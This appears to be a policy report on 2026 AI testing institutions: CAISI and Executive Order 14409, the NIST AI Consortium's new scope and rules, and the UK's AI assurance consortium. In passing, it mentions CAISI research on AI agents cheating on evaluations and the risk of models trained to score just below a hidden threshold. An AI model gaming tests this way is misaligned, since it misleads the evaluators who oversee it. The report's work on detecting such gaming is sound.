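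CAISI can publish what it learns about testing without publishing the tests. One way it can do this is through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which it founded in November 2024. The members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they met companies and technical organisations in San Diego to compare methods for automated evaluations, in which software puts the questions to a model and scores the answers.

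The network published a list of key practices and open questions on 13 February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says it reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, so other members might describe CAISI's influence differently. NIST also wrote that CAISI would use the network to advocate for American interests, so the list is partly a product of negotiation.

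The draft guide is meant to help evaluators make their tests valid (the test measures what it claims to), transparent and reproducible. NIST took public comments on it until 31 March 2026, so even firms that had never seen a classified test could challenge the advice. CAISI also published research on how agents cheat on standard evaluations, which evaluators can use to check whether an agent solved a problem or found a way round it. Outsiders can apply this research without knowing which company's model prompted it, but they can't check whether CAISI's confidential results support its advice.

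### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The process was to include a threshold above which the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government early access if it does.

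The order sets the access period at up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. News reports often described it as up to 30 days before a model's release, but public release may come later. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

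| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, which consult NIST and others |
| Subject | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, and general capabilities | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Time of access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

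The order left CAISI's agreements in place but gave much of the authority over cyber testing to security agencies. Some officials complained that it assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials had also told CAISI to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order, though CAISI continued testing. The order does not forbid CAISI to publish, so the restriction was a separate decision by officials.

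Some companies supported government testing. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's technical ability. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that Microsoft's Natasha Crampton had said in May that CAISI's expertise complemented the company's own tests. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reported that industry representatives objected to a longer review window in an earlier draft of the order because they said it would slow product releases. These positions are compatible, since a developer may prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that might delay a launch, and still want the test to be short.

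### The talks on voluntary release standards

In early July the administration was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access in the United States and abroad. These would be terms for releasing a model, not a voluntary consensus standard. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it.

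Accounts of the companies' part in the framework differ slightly. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's Croatian article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both can be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. Either way, the largest developers had a chance to be heard that small firms and civil society groups apparently did not, and Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to take part.

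The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to release the framework. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite their September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

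There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The case for hiding the confidentiality rules or the criteria for trusted partners is much weaker, because publishing them would not reveal any test questions.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators cited both cases in a letter of 3 August. They warned that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models, and wanted Congress to put a public process into law. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have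 tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. If so, a developer could cooperate fully with CAISI and still not know what the government would do next.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside check for errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres would add time and expense, but they could review classified tests without relying on developers' money. The public still would not see the tests, but someone other than their designer would have examined them.

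By November the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics feared would let politics influence its findings. Others thought the move might bring it more attention and money. The centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It still produced some guidance, and on 24 November NIST asked for public comments on a CAISSI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure what a person can do with an AI system that they could not do without it.

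## The NIST AI Consortium since May 2026

NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and gave it a new scope. The change had begun more than a year earlier in the cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) that members sign. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which NIST had founded the consortium to help carry out. In early March 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST sent members an updated CRADA that instructed scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside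 partners.

The list of expertise that NIST now asks of members fits these reports, since it omits all three phrases, which were on the 2023 list. NIST was slower to change what it told the public. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated as late as June 2025, still described work on trustworthy and responsible AI.

The law firm King & Spalding noted that over 140 experts attended a consortium workshop on how AI agents use software tools, and that NIST published the lessons in August 2025. The experts suggested several ways to classify agents' use of tools. The published lessons are a small exception to FedScoop's complaint that NIST shared no record of what the group had accomplished.

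### The AI Action Plan and the new scope

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST convene the consortium. The wording of the recommendation, which NIST quoted in its March 2026 slides, comes almost entirely from the 2023 founding notice. Both texts call for a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". In the notice, the purpose of these was "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", which the plan shortened to "to promote the development of AI".

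NIST (2026) put the change into effect with a Federal Register notice (91 FR 32007). It cited the plan as well as Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In its press release, NIST wrote that the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. It also wanted the group to help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem" and promote the use of American AI technology.

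Testing products can help promote them, because buyers who trust a test are more likely to buy a product that passed it. The two aims conflict when an American product fails, because members would have helped produce a result that hurts the sales they are supposed to encourage. Foreign customers may wonder whether the consortium would choose a test that an American product was likely to fail.

Entry is more open than in 2024, when NIST stopped taking applications. There is now no deadline, and NIST expects to review applicants about twice a year. According to its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST also encourages foreign organisations to apply. It screens every applicant, and each member's CRADA must name everyone who takes part, even informally. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the new direction.

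PolicyRisk's commercial summary of the notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), also mentions separate groups for national-security research. NIST alone would choose their members, and extra security rules would apply. If NIST forms such groups, a few consortium members could come closer to the sensitive testing that CAISI does under its agreements with developers.

### The six task groups

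NIST planned six task groups for the renamed consortium. Sorted by strand, two of them work on standards and four on evaluation.

| Task group | Strand | What NIST wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Standards | Tools for finding out whether a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
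| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Evaluation | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts in NIST's ARIA programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Evaluation | A list of gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation, in order of priority |
| BENGAL | Evaluation, and research on remedies | Ways to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Evaluation | Shared insights on new methods of measurement in these fields |

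NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme gives organisations resources for evaluating their own systems and for judging what good or harm a system does once people use it. Annotation usually means that people read and label a system's outputs, as the two teams did in the chatbot example. A good tool kit would give every annotator the same written rules, but someone would still have to teach the annotators to apply them.

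BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) brings together NIST and IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence agencies. Its group is to look for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The inclusion of misinformation is surprising because the Action Plan also asked NIST to delete references to it from the AI Risk Management Framework. Officials probably saw an analyst misled by a model as a different problem from false claims in public debate.

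Several risks from the consortium's first period therefore remain on its agenda, under a different stated purpose. A test of how often a model leaks secrets is much the same whether its purpose is to protect the public or to let an intelligence agency use the model with confidence. But the purpose affects which tests members develop first. In December 2024 NIST reported consortium work on red-teaming and synthetic content, and neither subject now has its own task group. NIST describes only the chemical and biological group as restarting, although it says in the FAQs that "much" of the earlier work will continue.

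### How a zero draft moves towards a standard

The zero drafts are the consortium's most visible link to formal standards. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz traced the project to two requests that NIST kept hearing, one for some AI standards as soon as possible and the other for a very wide range of experts to help write them. These requests are hard to meet together because a committee that consults more people usually takes longer. NIST's idea is to consult widely before the formal process begins and then give a standards organisation a nearly complete text.

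The draft on documentation has gone furthest. NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025 and offered four topics. After hearing from stakeholders, it chose documentation and TEVV, and put aside synthetic content and a vocabulary for the parts of an AI system. NIST published its first text on documentation, the *Extended Outline* (2025), on 12 September. It asked reviewers who were short of time to start with the templates. It wanted to know whether the templates balanced detail against flexibility, which parts to require or only recommend, and how to include information about testing. Comments closed on 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

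Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) turned the outline into a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, which NIST released in July 2026. The draft lists fields that a public document about a model or dataset should or could contain. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, described two benefits in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). Readers could compare documents more easily, and organisations that can't afford to design their own templates would have a starting point.

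Whether companies' results can be compared depends largely on which fields the standard makes compulsory. If a chatbot's maker has to report a leak rate but not how it defined a leak or sampled the prompts, it can comply and still publish a number that nobody can compare with another company's.

Comments on the full draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST has two steps left: a revision, which it said might be the final one, and submission to a standards organisation. It doesn't appear to have announced either step by the end of November. A committee that takes up the proposal will put it through the usual consensus procedure and probably change it.

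The TEVV draft is further behind. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September, but had not published a draft by the end of July 2026. NIST (2025) intends the document as a general framework that helps people choose suitable tests without prescribing particular methods. It is also meant to fit with the testing standards of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.

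Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, objected that evaluation is wider than TEVV and also includes benchmarking, safety-focused evaluations, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The objection has a practical point, even though NIST could define TEVV to include all of these. NIST plans to build the framework around requirements and objectives that each organisation sets for itself. If the chatbot company's requirements cover only addresses in plain view, its product can meet all of them while revealing addresses spelled out in words. Exploratory testing looks for failures that nobody thought to write into the requirements.

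It is too early to say whether zero drafts save time. The documentation project took 16 months to go from announcement to full draft, even though many documentation templates already existed, and the formal stage is still to come. Zero drafts will save time only if the committee argues less because NIST has already heard the arguments.

Dunietz said NIST gathers views on the drafts through four channels: the consortium, email, listening sessions that outside organisations hold, and a working group that coordinates AI standards. Outsiders can read emailed comments, which become part of the public record, but not a task group's unpublished discussions.

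Early advice can be influential because a committee that receives a full text is likely to spend more time on the wording than on whether NIST chose the right subject or left something out. OMB's balance rule for consensus standards applies to the committee's own process, which begins after NIST has made these choices. NIST says openly that the drafts are its own proposals, and a committee is free to reject them.

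### Skills training moves elsewhere

None of the six groups is devoted to workforce skills. The first consortium had no such group either, although guidance on skills was one of its nine tasks. "Workforce skills" is still on the list of expertise that members may bring, so a university could join based on its training courses and find no group that works on training.

Federal work on AI training now takes place mostly in other programmes. In an April 2025 executive order on AI education, the president asked the Department of Labor to expand AI apprenticeships and the Department of Education to support teacher training. NIST runs NICE, a cybersecurity education programme, and scheduled a meeting of the programme's community council for November 2026. NICE maintains a competency framework that lists the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity work, which NIST could use as a model if it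 wanted to write one for AI testers. NIST also holds public webinars on AI. More than 1,700 people registered for the March 2026 webinar on international AI standards, and over 1,000 registered for the next one, on measuring AI agents.

These programmes mainly serve students, workers who use AI and people who defend computer networks. They give employers little help in judging whether an applicant can label a chatbot's replies consistently. NIST may have sensible reasons to wait, since a course on TEVV would need rewriting if the final TEVV standard differed from what the course taught. But the annotation group could teach consistent labelling now, and its tool kit will be more useful if it does.

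### What changed in the list of expertise

The founding notice listed 17 fields of expertise. The version on the application page that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 11.

| Fields in the 2023 list | In October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI | Removed |
| AI fairness, human-AI teaming and interaction, socio-technical methodologies | Removed |
| AI red-teaming | Removed; "security vulnerabilities" is new |
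| Metrology, governance, system design and development, deployment, explainability and interpretability | Kept, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" |
| Data and data documentation, TEVV, workforce skills, psychometrics, economic analysis | Kept |

Some of these deletions matter less than they seem to. A red-teamer who finds ways round a model's safeguards could apply as an expert in security vulnerabilities. "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are broad labels, and an expert in either could probably apply under TEVV or governance. Fairness is harder to fit under the remaining categories. A model that gives worse medical advice to one group of patients than to another may have no security vulnerability, and whether anyone tests for the difference depends on who writes the requirements. Removing human-AI interaction also matters, because many harms depend on what people do with a system's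 answers.

NIST does not bar anyone from raising these subjects, and its list of members under the new name still includes Black in AI and Apollo Research alongside Amazon and Anthropic. But an organisation that specialises in fairness has less reason to apply, and a member that wants to assign staff to fairness work has no listed field to cite as justification.

The change to "super intelligence" has a different origin. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has adopted the term in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, but the AI Risk Management Framework beneath it and the NIST AI Consortium kept their old names.

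Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. By that definition, the application page asks for experience in deploying systems that nobody has yet built. Applicants will understand what NIST means, so the immediate harm is small. The ambiguity would matter more in a technical standard. Its readers may work in other countries, where the older term is still normal, and they need to know whether a test for "super intelligence" applies to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

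### What members may say in public

The amended CRADA also restricts what members may say about the consortium. In its July 2026 FAQs, NIST limits them to a short statement that it has written. According to this statement, the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses any product or service used. NIST adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the text. Members may repost consortium news on social media if NIST published it first. A member planning an opinion piece must send the draft to NIST for review by its public affairs office.

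At the 2024 launch, by contrast, NIST published a page of members' own statements. Adobe, for example, argued that AI tools must earn trust to succeed commercially.

NIST has good reason to control the use of its name. Its reputation rests on impartial measurement, and a company could easily present membership as a sign that NIST has found its product safe. Customers might believe it, since few know that membership is first come, first served and doesn't require product testing. An agency may also worry that one of nearly 300 members will announce a preliminary finding as settled, or reveal something another member shared in confidence.

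A narrower rule would deal with most of these problems. NIST could forbid members to mention the consortium in advertising, require its disclaimer wherever else they mention it, and rely on the CRADA to protect secrets. The director of QED-C, the quantum consortium, publicly told Congress how many members it had and what its studies had found, and QED-C still works with NIST. Under NIST's current rule, a member of the AI consortium apparently can't tell a reporter that its task group has met twice or that it disagrees with the group's conclusions.

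Needing NIST's permission to publish articles about the consortium's work hurts civil society groups more than companies. A company that dislikes a draft can object privately to officials or ask a trade association to object. A small advocacy group often has little influence apart from its ability to speak publicly. If most members of a task group voted to leave fairness out of a template, an advocacy group that had argued for including it would need NIST's permission to publish an article about the decision.

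The restriction covers only statements about the consortium, so members can presumably still publish their views on AI policy in general, although the FAQs do not say which opinion pieces need clearance. Members can also send NIST comments on a zero draft, as anyone can, and these comments become public. Even so, outsiders now depend almost entirely on NIST to learn where members disagree with it.

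NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. It doesn't appear to have published anything from the task groups by the end of November, which is not surprising after less than four months. Members may know more, because NIST wrote on its application page that it would give them the complete list of the consortium's activities, with "goals and outcomes". On the same page, NIST still calls the consortium's work a "hub for interested parties", as it did in the 2023 notice, but leaves out that notice's promise of openness.

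## The UK AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, mainly to work on workforce skills, an area for which neither version of NIST's consortium had a group. DSIT chose BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, a professional body for computing, to lead it. The consortium's members are to prepare for AI assurance to become a recognised profession. Other British bodies continue to test frontier models, develop measurement methods and write standards.

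### A market where buyers can't judge quality

DSIT explained its reasons in its September 2025 roadmap on third-party assurance, in which an independent firm checks a system that someone else built or uses. The UK government concluded that the quality of what assurance firms sell is unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A bank that pays for an audit of its chatbot may be unable to tell whether trained assessors read the chatbot's replies. Careful firms then struggle to charge for the extra work, and can lose customers to a cheaper, careless rival.

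Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled what an assurer should know. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied one role, the AI auditor, and found that auditors must judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit an organisation's governance rely more on leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and few have much practical use.

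The government also sees AI assurance as an industry worth building. It valued the UK market at £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 and forecast more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. The roadmap refers to an economic analysis by DSIT but does not explain how DSIT calculated either figure.

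The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for eleven years to reach £18.8 billion. When BCS announced the consortium, Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, spoke of potential six-fold growth over the next decade. That would bring the market to about £6 billion, less than a third of the government's figure, and the announcement includes both numbers without explaining the difference. The 2024 estimate covers over 524 companies, and the government acknowledged that third-party assurers, the firms the roadmap is meant to help, make up a relatively small part of the market. The government's forecast is best treated as a hopeful scenario, since a shortage of trusted assurers is only one reason organisations don't adopt AI.

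### Why the government started with people

The government compared three schemes that could help a buyer recognise good assurance.

| Scheme | What it vouches for | Main attraction | Main obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's competence | Firms can show that they employ qualified staff | No agreed list of skills and no clear training route |
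| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Customers get a consistent service from different firms | New and little-used standards, and high costs for small firms |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | A mark of credibility that may also help firms sell abroad | Few suitable standards, and services that vary widely |

The government decided that professional certification and registration schemes had the greatest potential in the near term. Certification helps a person build expertise in a subject, while registration means that an authority checks someone's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as it does for dentists and lawyers. The government thought it was too early to create a regulated body for AI assurers. It wanted a skills framework and a code of ethics first, then a certificate or register, possibly beginning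 with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a professional standard that employers can use to judge whether a candidate has the right specialist skills.

Process certification looked harder because assurers often combine several procedures to suit a customer, who would learn little about the rest of the job from a certificate for one of them. The variety of services also complicates accreditation. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) was already running a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term. Such a certificate has limits, since a well-managed assurance firm can still fail to detect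 an address that a chatbot spells out in words.

Starting with people makes sense because the field changes quickly and an auditor's skills can outlast a certified procedure. But good auditors still need shared definitions. Training alone did not bring the two teams in the chatbot example to the same count, and without common standards, auditors across the profession could each correctly apply a different definition.

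### Five workstreams for the first year

BCS divides the consortium's work into five parts, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | Task | Due in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what practitioners need to know, and how people can move in from fields such as cybersecurity or internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Set standards for behaviour, independence and accountability | A voluntary code and a registration process |
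| Information access | Find out what assurers need to see for each type of work, and what stops them from seeing it | Requirements on information access |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Examine the data standards behind assurance and how the UK's approach fits with those of the EU and US | Recommendations |
| Building the profession | Compare certification with registration, and plan how the profession could grow | A vision paper and recommendations |

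The skills framework, the code and the information requirements come from the roadmap, and BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* calls them the consortium's core deliverables. The other two workstreams will produce advice. The international workstream matters most to firms that want to sell in other countries, because a qualification that only British employers recognise would be of little use abroad. BCS intends to draw on its work with SFIA, a skills framework for IT jobs, and IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, for this workstream.

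BCS appears to be moving faster on registration than the government planned. The roadmap left a certification or registration scheme until after the first year's work, but BCS has included a registration process among the first year's products. BCS has recommended that AI practitioners be required to register, ideally with chartered status, and it welcomed the roadmap as reflecting what its members had long recommended. The government had cited BCS's call for registration as evidence of growing demand.

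The fifth workstream is supposed to weigh registration against certification. BCS has an interest in the outcome, because a register would probably bring it more members and influence. BCS also knows how to run a profession, which is a good reason to put it in charge. If the consortium publishes its reasons for preferring one scheme, outsiders can judge whether the choice suits buyers of assurance as well as it suits BCS.

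### Companies advise from outside the core

The core group includes BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. The other members are two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. Emma McGuigan, a technologist and BCS fellow, is the chair, and the chief executive of BCS is her deputy.

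No AI developer belongs to the core. Companies take part through an Industry Advisory Group that techUK leads. The consortium also has observers, but BCS does not name them in its list of founding members. In the American consortium, by contrast, OpenAI and Google joined on the same terms as universities and advocacy groups. The British design makes it harder for the companies being examined to write the rules for their examiners. It also keeps specialist assurance firms out of the core, even though they know the work and will have to hire people under the new framework.

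The advisory group may be more influential than its name suggests. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK described itself as a delivery partner and said that industry's insight must inform every workstream of the roadmap. The association represents both companies that build assurance tools and companies that buy AI, and their interests can differ. A seller of audits, for example, may welcome a strict skills requirement that makes audits more expensive for the buyer. If techUK passes on only a common position, the core group may not learn that techUK's members disagreed.

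Civil society has less representation. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only core organisation that works mainly on how technology affects the public, and it may need to follow all five workstreams with a few researchers. Its senior researcher Lara Groves supported the project at the launch, saying that professional assurance could help achieve responsible AI in the public interest.

### Who tests, measures and writes standards

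In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described these jobs separately when he explained the government's approach to Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records him listing the AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds expertise inside government, the wider assurance sector, and regulation at the point where people use AI.

AISI tests advanced models for security risks, often before their release. Assurance covers a much wider range of systems, such as a hospital's booking software or a bank's chatbot, and AISI will never examine most of them. NPL, the national measurement institute, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop reliable ways of testing claims about safety and performance. BSI is the national standards body, and UKAS is the national accreditation body.

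BSI, NPL and UKAS can coordinate with BCS inside the consortium's core group. AISI is not a core member, which leaves a gap because it has more experience of testing frontier models than any of those four. People who write a skills framework need to know which mistakes testers make, and trainees need realistic material to practise on. AISI could supply both through an informal arrangement, but the consortium's published plans do not describe one.

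Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should take a much larger part. They propose that AISI help develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into the standard tool for assurance firms. AISI would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would vouch for those that qualify. Common software would make results easier to reproduce and give trainees one set of tools to learn, but it would not settle definitions, such as what counts as a leak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

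The government has put much more money into AISI than into assurance. In its roadmap, it promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods and tools. In October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some difference is reasonable, because testing frontier models is expensive and missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. But most people in Britain are more likely to encounter AI in ordinary products that AISI does not test.

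### How much assurers should see

An assurer may need to know what a system is meant to do, what data went into it and what comes out, how the model works, who monitors it and how the organisation governs it. The roadmap describes levels of access from documents alone to "white box" access to the system's inner workings. The right level depends on the task. An auditor counting leaks in the chatbot example needs to send questions and check the replies against customer records, and must also be able to change the chatbot's data if the test involves planting fictitious records. Neither task requires the model's weights, though an auditor who wants to know why the model leaks may have to examine its training data.

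Without such a list, a company may refuse reasonable requests because it wants to protect its secrets, or it may hand over customer data that the auditor doesn't need. The consortium's information workstream is therefore useful to both companies and auditors, and it should be easier to agree on than a rule that only demands more openness. techUK's *Supporting the DSIT Trusted Third Party Assurance Roadmap* announced a workshop on the subject for May 2026, where companies and assurers were to discuss access, commercial sensitivities, security and regulation.

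The harder cases involve an auditor, the organisation being audited and the developer that supplied its AI. techUK points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it. A bank can open its own records to an auditor, but it can't share the training data of a model it rents if only the developer has that data. Guidance for firms that commission assurance will not bind the developer. A large bank could demand access in its purchase contract, but a small charity would have little chance of getting it.

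Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so even the government depends on developers' goodwill. They cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. A private assurer without AISI's reputation or government backing has less bargaining power.

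The roadmap suggests three remedies: best-practice guidelines, transparency standards, and secure environments in which an auditor can test a system without taking its data away. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted the third. The consortium is working towards the guidelines, which are the quickest to produce but also the easiest to ignore. The government has promised only to explore ways of putting them into practice. The code of ethics could require assurers to report what a client refused to show them, so that buyers would know how far to trust the result even if the client disclosed nothing more.

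### Who pays the assurer

A company usually chooses and pays the firm that checks its system. Suppose two firms with well-trained staff offer to audit the invented chatbot. One counts published office numbers as leaks and would report a leak rate of 4.2%, while the other excludes them and would report 3%. Both are honest, but the company has a reason to hire the second, which gives the first a reason to change its definition before it bids again.

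The consortium's brief for the code of ethics mentions independence, so the code may well cover conflicts of interest. It could forbid assurers to audit systems they helped design or to accept fees that depend on the result. But the code will be voluntary and will apply only to individuals, while their employers sign the contracts and decide promotions. An auditor who refuses to soften a finding could therefore lose their job even if they remain on the register.

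Accreditation would address this more directly, because UKAS assesses whether an organisation, not just its staff, can work impartially. The drawback of beginning with people is that a buyer may be able to look up an auditor's qualifications years before anyone has checked the impartiality of most audit firms. The government had a fair reason to delay accreditation, since there were few standards to accredit firms against, but that shortage strengthens the case for starting on those standards now.

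Changing who chooses the assurer might also help. According to techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. An insurer that must pay for a chatbot's leaks wants an accurate count of them. If it appointed the auditor itself, the auditor would gain nothing by being lenient. In its later paper on critical infrastructure, techUK also favours evidence that several buyers can reuse, which would save a supplier from paying repeatedly for the same audit. The savings could be large, but every buyer would then rely on an auditor the supplier had chosen.

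Members of the consortium have commercial interests too. On 14 October 2026 BSI launched three AI assessment services, one of which tests finished applications such as chatbots for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI supported the launch with research in which 67 percent of business leaders said outside validation would make them trust AI tools more. This is only modest evidence of demand, because saying so doesn't commit a manager to buying anything. BSI is now helping to define the skills that its competitors' staff will need, and a large organisation can meet demanding requirements more easily than a small one. Its experience of selling assessments may still improve the framework if other members check whether each requirement makes audits better or just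 more expensive.

### Progress by late 2026

DSIT convened the consortium for an initial year, so its first products are due by about June 2027. Around the start of December 2026, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* said delivery of the roadmap was "well underway", citing the consortium's work on the profession and the launch of NPL's centre. The consortium does not appear to have published its skills framework, code of ethics or information requirements by then. It is not late, as half the year remains, but outsiders have nothing yet to test or criticise.

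In July 2026, a few weeks after the consortium's launch, a new prime minister abolished DSIT, the department that had set it up, and divided its functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* places AISI and AI strategy in the Cabinet Office but does not mention AI assurance. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was waiting for official confirmation of which department the consortium would belong to. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake that would make coordination harder.

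The two departments most likely to take over the consortium have different priorities. According to a government letter to a parliamentary committee, summarised in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the Cabinet Office is responsible for overall AI strategy, while the business department has some responsibility for AI growth and innovation. In the Cabinet Office, the consortium would be close to AISI and its testers. The business department might be more interested in the £18.8 billion market. In the letter, reported on 10 September, the government also said that it had not settled which departments would take a few policy areas, and that it expected to finish the transfers by the end of that month. No public statement since then appears to say which department will receive the consortium's recommendations or pay for a second year.

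## Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

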